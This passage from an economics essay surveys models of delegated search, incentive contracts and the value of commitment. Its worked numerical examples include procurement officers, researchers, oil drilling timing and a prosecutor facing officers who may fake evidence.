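An agent may also stop too soon because searching is tedious and he doesn't care about the result. In *Optimal delegated search with learning and no monetary transfers* (Bajoori and Wirtz, 2022), a company sends a procurement officer to find a low price. He is on a fixed salary and wants to finish quickly. Unlike the company, he knows whether the market is cheap or expensive.

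In the numerical example, the market is cheap with probability 2/3 and expensive otherwise. In a cheap market, the item is worth 25 to the company, and offers are 5, 10 or 20 with equal probability. In an expensive market, the item is worth 100, and offers are 20 or 40 with probability 10% each and 60 with probability 80%. Each offer the officer collects costs the company 2 in delay.

If a company knew whether the market was cheap or expensive, it would buy at 10 or less in a cheap market and at 20 in an expensive one. But if it simply asks the officer, he always says the market is expensive, because a limit of 20 lets him stop after one offer in a cheap market.

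One remedy is a single rule for both markets, with a price limit that rises as the search goes on. Each failure to find a low price makes it more likely that the market is expensive, so the company becomes willing to pay more.

The other remedy is to let the officer choose between two rules. If he says the market is cheap, he must find a price of 10 or less. If he says it is expensive, he may pay 20 but must bring at least two offers. In a cheap market, finding a price of 10 or less takes 1.5 offers on average, fewer than the two he would need if he lied, so he prefers to tell the truth. In an expensive market, the two-offer minimum raises the average number of offers only from 10 to 10.1.

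| Rule | Company's expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Company knows the market (first best) | 29.67 |
| Choice of two rules, with a minimum of two offers | 29.60 |
| Best single rule with a rising limit | 29.24 |
| Company believes whatever the officer says | 27.56 |

(Bajoori and Wirtz report about 28.3 for the single rule, but their calculation doesn't let the officer return to an earlier offer under that rule, as he can under the other. If he can do so under both, the best single rule holds the limit at 10 for two offers and then raises it to 20.)

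Many organisations require several quotes for expensive purchases, and people usually explain this as a way to find a better price or prevent collusion. In the example, the requirement is there to stop the officer from saying that a cheap market is expensive. Once he has said that the market is expensive and found a price of 20, a second offer gives the company no useful information because no lower price exists, and the company would like to waive the requirement.

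The company can do slightly better still by adjusting the price limits. Bajoori and Wirtz show that the best pair of rules sets the limit a little above the first-best level in the cheap market and a little below it in the expensive market, which lets the company require fewer offers.

The minimum works only if the officer cannot easily fake offers and has to declare the state of the market before he starts searching. If he can search in secret first, he will say the market is cheap if he soon finds a low price and expensive if he doesn't. The two rules then amount to a single rule with a rising limit, and the company might as well choose the best rule of that kind.

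### Paying for results

The principal can also pay the agent to keep looking. In *Optimal delegated search with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Ulbricht, 2016), the agent may know more than the principal about how good the results are likely to be, and she may be unable to see how much he searches. Neither problem does harm on its own. If she can count his searches, she reimburses him for each one, and he has no reason to mislead her about the prospects. If she knows the prospects, she sets the right target and pays a bonus for reaching it. For example, if a search costs him 1 and one result in ten meets the target, a bonus of 10 just covers his expected costs.

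When the principal faces both problems, an agent who knows that good results are common can say they are rare and collect a bonus meant for a hard search. The principal's best response is to offer a choice of contracts, each with a fixed bonus for reaching a particular target, but the search still almost always ends too early. Ulbricht cites evidence from American housing that estate agents' own homes sell for 3.7% more than their clients' and stay on the market 9.5 days longer.

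In *The When and How of Delegated Search*, Zorc, Tsetlin and colleagues find that a different form of payment works best, with a fixed fee per period plus a bonus for finding a suitable option. The principal sets the schedule in advance. Over time, the bonus shrinks and more options count as suitable. If the contract cannot depend on an option's value, the agent at first gets a small bonus for every option he brings, whether or not the principal accepts it. Later he gets a larger bonus, but only for an option she accepts. The results also suggest that a firm should search for itself if it cares most about quality and hire someone if it cares most about speed.

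A principal may know too little about the agent's options to set a target for each. In *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025), she knows only one of the projects he could try, and she wants the contract that does best in the worst case. The best contracts resemble debt, paying the agent only if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the known project costs the agent 10 to try and yields 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 40 after the cost. If the principal takes the first 80 of any result and the agent keeps the rest, he expects to receive 10, which just covers his cost, and she expects 40.

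Suppose he also has a safe project she does not know about, which yields 30 at no cost. Under the debt contract, 30 earns him nothing, so he may as well try the risky project too, and she still gets the 30 if it fails. If he instead received 20% of any result, the risky project would again just cover his cost, but he could earn 6 by delivering the safe one and stopping, which would leave her with 24. A larger share would make him more willing to take risks, but she would keep less of what he found. The most she can guarantee herself with a share is 30, by giving him 40%, whereas the debt contract guarantees her the full 40.

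## When commitment adds nothing, or is not believed

Some good rules need no binding promise, because the principal never wants to break them. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies a principal, say a manager, who lets an agent, say a researcher, divide his time between routine work and a risky project. A good project produces successes at random times but at a constant average rate, while a bad one never produces any. Both see how he spends his time and whether successes arrive, but he starts out knowing more about the project's chances than she does. He also values successes more, so he wants to keep trying for longer. She can't pay him to reveal what he knows and can only restrict what he does.

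Every month without a success makes the project look worse, and a single success proves that it is good. Each of them would give up once the probability that the project is good had fallen to

r / (r + (λ + r)η),

where r is the discount rate, λ is the success rate of a good project, and η is how much more a good project is worth to that person than routine work, as a share of the value of routine work. The researcher's η is higher, so his cutoff is lower.

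In an invented example, the discount rate is 10% a year, a good project succeeds once every two and a half years on average, and η is 0.4 for the manager and 0.8 for the researcher. The manager would stop when the probability that the project is good fell to one third. The researcher would continue until it fell to one fifth, 1.7 years later. If she asked him how promising the project was and set the deadline based on his answer, he would exaggerate.

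### A deadline she is happy to enforce

Guo's best rule is a cutoff on beliefs, which the manager can implement as a deadline. The researcher does as he likes until the deadline, and must stop if he has had no success by then. A conclusive success lifts the deadline. If successes are only encouraging, each one extends it. Guo mentions Google Wave, which Google cancelled in August 2010 after it missed a goal set by executives.

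Suppose the manager thinks the researcher's starting belief is equally likely to be anything between one third and five sixths. This satisfies Guo's condition for the rule to be optimal, and the best deadline is about three and a half years.

| Researcher's starting belief | Manager would stop after | Researcher would stop after | He stops under the rule after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
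| 50% | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 67% | 3.5 years | 5.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 80% | 5.2 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |

Researchers whose initial belief is below 67% experiment for too long from the manager's point of view, and those who start above it experiment too little. If routine work alone is worth 100 to her, the rule gives her 107.8. Her first best, in which she knows the researcher's belief and controls the search, is worth 108.9. Leaving everything to the researcher would give her 107.5, and setting the best single trial period for all researchers would give her 107.4.

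She has no reason to break this rule. If the researcher gives up early, it is because he thinks the project has only a one-in-five chance of being good. She would have stopped at one in three, so she won't ask him to carry on. If he keeps going, that is encouraging, because a pessimist would have quit by then. After three years without a success, she can infer that he started above 45%, and she puts the project's chances at 35%, still enough for her to continue. At the deadline her estimate reaches exactly one third, the point at which she would stop. She would like to make an exception for the most optimistic researchers, but everyone still working would claim to be one of them.

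Guo's proof covers every situation that can arise while both sides follow the rule. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) applies a stricter test that also covers situations the rule would never produce. In its model, a regulator limits an agent's progress with a technology. Only one mechanism, an adaptive speed limit, passes this test and is also robust in the paper's sense.

### Time runs one way

Guo's researcher wants to continue for longer than the manager does. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) point out in *Timing Decisions in Organizations* that if he wanted to stop sooner than she did, she would be tempted to break the best rule. They use their own model to explain why the direction of the disagreement matters so much.

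An oil company's head office must decide when to drill a well. The regional manager knows how much oil there is and can give advice at any time, but he prefers a different date from head office. In the paper's simplest example, the ideal date is equally likely to be any time between one and two years from now, and head office's loss is the square of its error in years. The manager's preferred date is always an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks, from the ideal one.

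If he prefers to drill late, he waits for his own preferred date and then recommends drilling. Head office realises that the best moment passed six and a half weeks ago, but it can't go back, so it drills at once. That is what he wants, so he has no reason to mislead it. If he hasn't recommended drilling after 1.875 years, head office drills without him. Head office would have chosen the same rule if it could commit, so commitment adds nothing.

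If he prefers to drill early, head office responds to the same kind of recommendation by waiting another six and a half weeks. He expects this and speaks sooner, so the date of his advice no longer reveals what he knows. He can convey only whether the ideal date is before or after 1.75 years, which he could have done in a single conversation at the start. (With a late bias, a single conversation would reveal only whether it is before or after 1.25 years. The published example has these two dates the wrong way round.)

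The table shows head office's expected loss, calculated from the example.

| Manager's bias | No advice | One conversation at the start | Advice over time, no commitment | Best rule with commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Early | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

With an early bias, the best rule is to drill whenever he recommends it, but not before 1.125 years. Head office could get the same result by handing him the decision on that date, provided it couldn't take the decision back. If his bias were half a year or more, head office would make no use of his advice even under this rule, and commitment would again add nothing.

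In the full model, where the oil price moves at random, Grenadier and colleagues find that commitment adds nothing for a late bias of any size, but does add something for a small or moderate early bias.

The police officer also wants a longer search than the prosecutor does, but the prosecutor's promise to him is still valuable because they disagree about the decision as well as the date. When a suspicious report arrives at the deadline, the prosecutor wants to drop the case, and she still can. Likewise, the drug regulator who wants to go back on a lenient standard can still ask for more trials. The passage of time stops the principal from breaking a promise only when breaking it would require acting in the past.

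Commitment over time is also unnecessary in a model where the principal provides the information. In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024) study a principal who reveals information gradually to influence when an agent stops and what he then does. Whatever the two sides' preferences, she has an optimal plan that she will still want to follow later.

### A general condition

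*The (No) Value of Commitment* gives a condition under which commitment adds nothing. After any small change to the principal's best rule, the agent must still have a best reply that, combined with the original rule, would give the principal the same payoff as before.

Roughly, if the principal were tempted to break her best rule, she could change the rule slightly in the tempting direction. If the agent kept behaving as before, she would gain, so the original rule could not have been her best. When the agent has a finite number of strategies, it is enough to check that her payoff doesn't jump at her best rule.

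The small trust game at the start, where commitment was valuable, has such a jump. The prosecutor's best rule is to trust half the files, which gives her 2.5, but if she trusts slightly fewer, the officer switches to a brief investigation and her payoff falls to about 0.5. Now suppose a bonus makes the officer do a long investigation whatever rule she chooses. Her payoff then rises steadily as she trusts fewer files, with no jump, so her best rule is to trust none of them, which she would do even without a promise.

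In the running example, a small doubt about reports at the deadline has little effect on naive search, although any doubt gives the officer a reason to fake sooner. Suppose reports can arrive once a day. Just before the deadline, waiting another day is worth about 0.0006 to the officer, and getting a charge instead of a dropped case is worth 0.05. If the prosecutor rejected one last-day report in a hundred, he would still wait until the last day to fake a report. If she rejected two in a hundred, he would fake one day sooner, which would hardly affect her.

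So the principal's payoff doesn't jump near naive search, even though the promise is valuable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only at her best rule. Naive search isn't her best rule, because she can safely reject a few late reports.

The better rule found earlier, in which she gradually becomes less likely to act on late reports, is much more fragile. The officer is indifferent about when to fake during that decline, so if she became even slightly less willing to act, he would fake as soon as the decline began. When σ, the probability that the officer is manipulative, is 0.3, her payoff would fall from 0.6629 to 0.6613, which is less than the 0.6622 she gets from naive search. Naive search gives her 0.0007 less than the better rule does when all goes as planned, but it can withstand a small misunderstanding.

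(The shortcut of looking for a jump relies on the agent having finitely many strategies. In continuous time the officer can fake at infinitely many moments, so the absence of a jump would not by itself prove that commitment is worthless.)

### Keeping the promise by not knowing

The prosecutor must still keep the naive promise when a report of guilt arrives at the deadline, and the model includes no mechanism that stops her from dropping the case. Boleslavsky suggests that she could set up an institution that lets her "plausibly deny" that evidence can be fake.

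Boleslavsky doesn't describe this institution, but the example suggests one possibility. Only the date of a report can reveal that it is fake. Suppose a clerk tracks the time, closes each file after 2.23 months, and passes any report to a prosecutor who doesn't know when the file was opened. With σ at 0.3, about 357 files in 1,000 produce real evidence of guilt and 86 produce fakes, and half of the fakes name guilty suspects. The prosecutor therefore puts the probability that a suspect named in an undated report is guilty at 90%, and she needs only 60% to charge. Even if every officer were manipulative, the probability would be 78%.

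She knows that some of the reports are fake, but she never sees one that she would want to reject, so accepting them is her best reply even without a promise. A promise to ignore the calendar is harder to believe, because she would always like to look at it.

Boleslavsky also warns that the pretence gets harder to maintain as people become more aware of faked evidence. If the principal's interests match society's, greater awareness can therefore do harm unless accountability increases too. The prosecutor already knows how common faking is, but publicity may lead a judge or a journalist to ask why she charged someone on evidence that turned up on the last day. If she responds by rejecting such evidence, officers will fake sooner, and with σ at 0.3 her payoff falls from 0.662 to 0.656.

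The condition about accountability matters because a large enough penalty for faking evidence would make the promise unnecessary. Deliberate ignorance makes officers harder to punish, since a prosecutor who maintains that nobody fakes evidence will have trouble identifying those who do. She can't solve this by accepting last-day reports and investigating only those afterwards, because the officer would then fake evidence a little earlier.

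Another objection is that the model takes the share of manipulative officers as given. An office known for asking no questions might attract more of them or tempt honest officers to become manipulative. If the share rose from 30% to more than about 55%, naive search would leave the prosecutor worse off than she was in equilibrium with the original 30%.

Faked evidence also harms the people she charges. Boleslavsky cites Gross and colleagues, who document planted evidence, coerced confessions, misrepresented forensic results and false testimony in American criminal cases. In the example, awareness alone would barely help innocent suspects, since faked evidence leads her to charge almost as many of them in equilibrium as under naive search. Penalising officers heavily enough for faking evidence would spare them all, which seems a much better reason to publicise the problem than to hide it.

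### How sure the officer has to be

Even a prosecutor who is bound by her promise may have trouble convincing the officer. Suppose some prosecutors are bound to search naively, others only say they are, and the officer can't tell which kind he is dealing with. The figures below extend the running example with σ = 0.3 and are not from the paper.

In the equilibrium without promises, the prosecutor waits until the hard deadline with probability 0.29. If no more than 29% of prosecutors are bound, the others can adjust their random stopping so that the officer faces the same odds as before. He then fakes at the same times, and a bound prosecutor gets 0.656, the same as if she had promised nothing.

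If half of the prosecutors are bound, there is an equilibrium in which faking starts after 1.37 months instead of 1.00, and nearly half the manipulative officers wait for the deadline. A bound prosecutor's payoff is 0.661, which gives her most of the gain she would get if the officer fully believed her. A prosecutor who only pretends to be bound gets 0.664, because she benefits from the officer's patience and closes the file before the deadline.

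*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion in a model of contracts. In the main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. The borrower then either repays or defaults and loses her endowment, whose size only she knows. A larger endowment gives her more commitment power because she loses more by defaulting. If the investor knew the endowment was worth at least 0.75, she could credibly offer 50% interest and would earn 0.25. If he knew it was worth 0.1, she could credibly offer only about 9% and would earn 0.083.

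Suppose four borrowers in five are strong, with endowments above 0.3, and the rest are weak, with endowments of 0.1. In one equilibrium, all borrowers offer 50%, the investor lends 0.2, the strong borrowers repay and the weak ones default. A strong borrower earns 0.1 and a weak one earns 0.3.

But a strong borrower could offer slightly less than 20% instead. If the investor trusted her, he would lend almost as much as before, and she would earn about 0.16. A weak borrower would not copy her, because the loan would be slightly smaller and a lower rate doesn't help someone who doesn't intend to pay the interest. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong borrower. A strong borrower then gains by making the offer, so the original equilibrium fails.

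Economists call this kind of inference the Intuitive Criterion. Li proves that in every equilibrium that survives it, all borrowers do only as well as the weakest type would if the investor knew her type, so a strong borrower gains nothing from commitment power that the investor can't see. In the example, all borrowers offer about 9% and earn 0.083.

Much of this resembles the prosecutor's situation. She wants the officer to wait, she is tempted to break her promise when he waits until the last day, and he waits less if he expects her to break it. Her hidden commitment power could be a private penalty for going back on her word. Such a penalty benefits nobody, so the relevant result is Li's extension to defaults that destroy value. That extension covers only equilibria in which the agent doesn't randomise, but the officer randomises in the calculation above.

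Another difference is that Li's principal decides whether to keep her promise after seeing what the agent has done, whereas the prosecutor can close the file before the officer acts, and she can't tell a fake report from a real one. It is also harder for the prosecutor to use a less generous offer to show that she will keep her word. If she promised to act on 99 last-day reports in 100 instead of all of them, and the officer believed her, he would still wait for the last day, so a prosecutor who meant to break her word would gladly make the same offer. Li's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether hidden commitment would be worthless in the news model.

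A promise can also fail because the agent doesn't see it clearly. Li cites a 1995 result by Bagwell that even slight noise in the follower's view of the leader's move can eliminate the value of commitment. An officer who knows the prosecutor's policy only by rumour may assume that anything unusual he hears is an error in the rumour.

Li concludes that information about commitment power helps only if it rules out the weakest type. The calculation for the prosecutor gives a similar result when few prosecutors are bound, since raising the share who are bound from 10% to 25% would change nothing. A published rule that visibly binds every prosecutor in the office would do more than a few prosecutors' private determination to keep their word.
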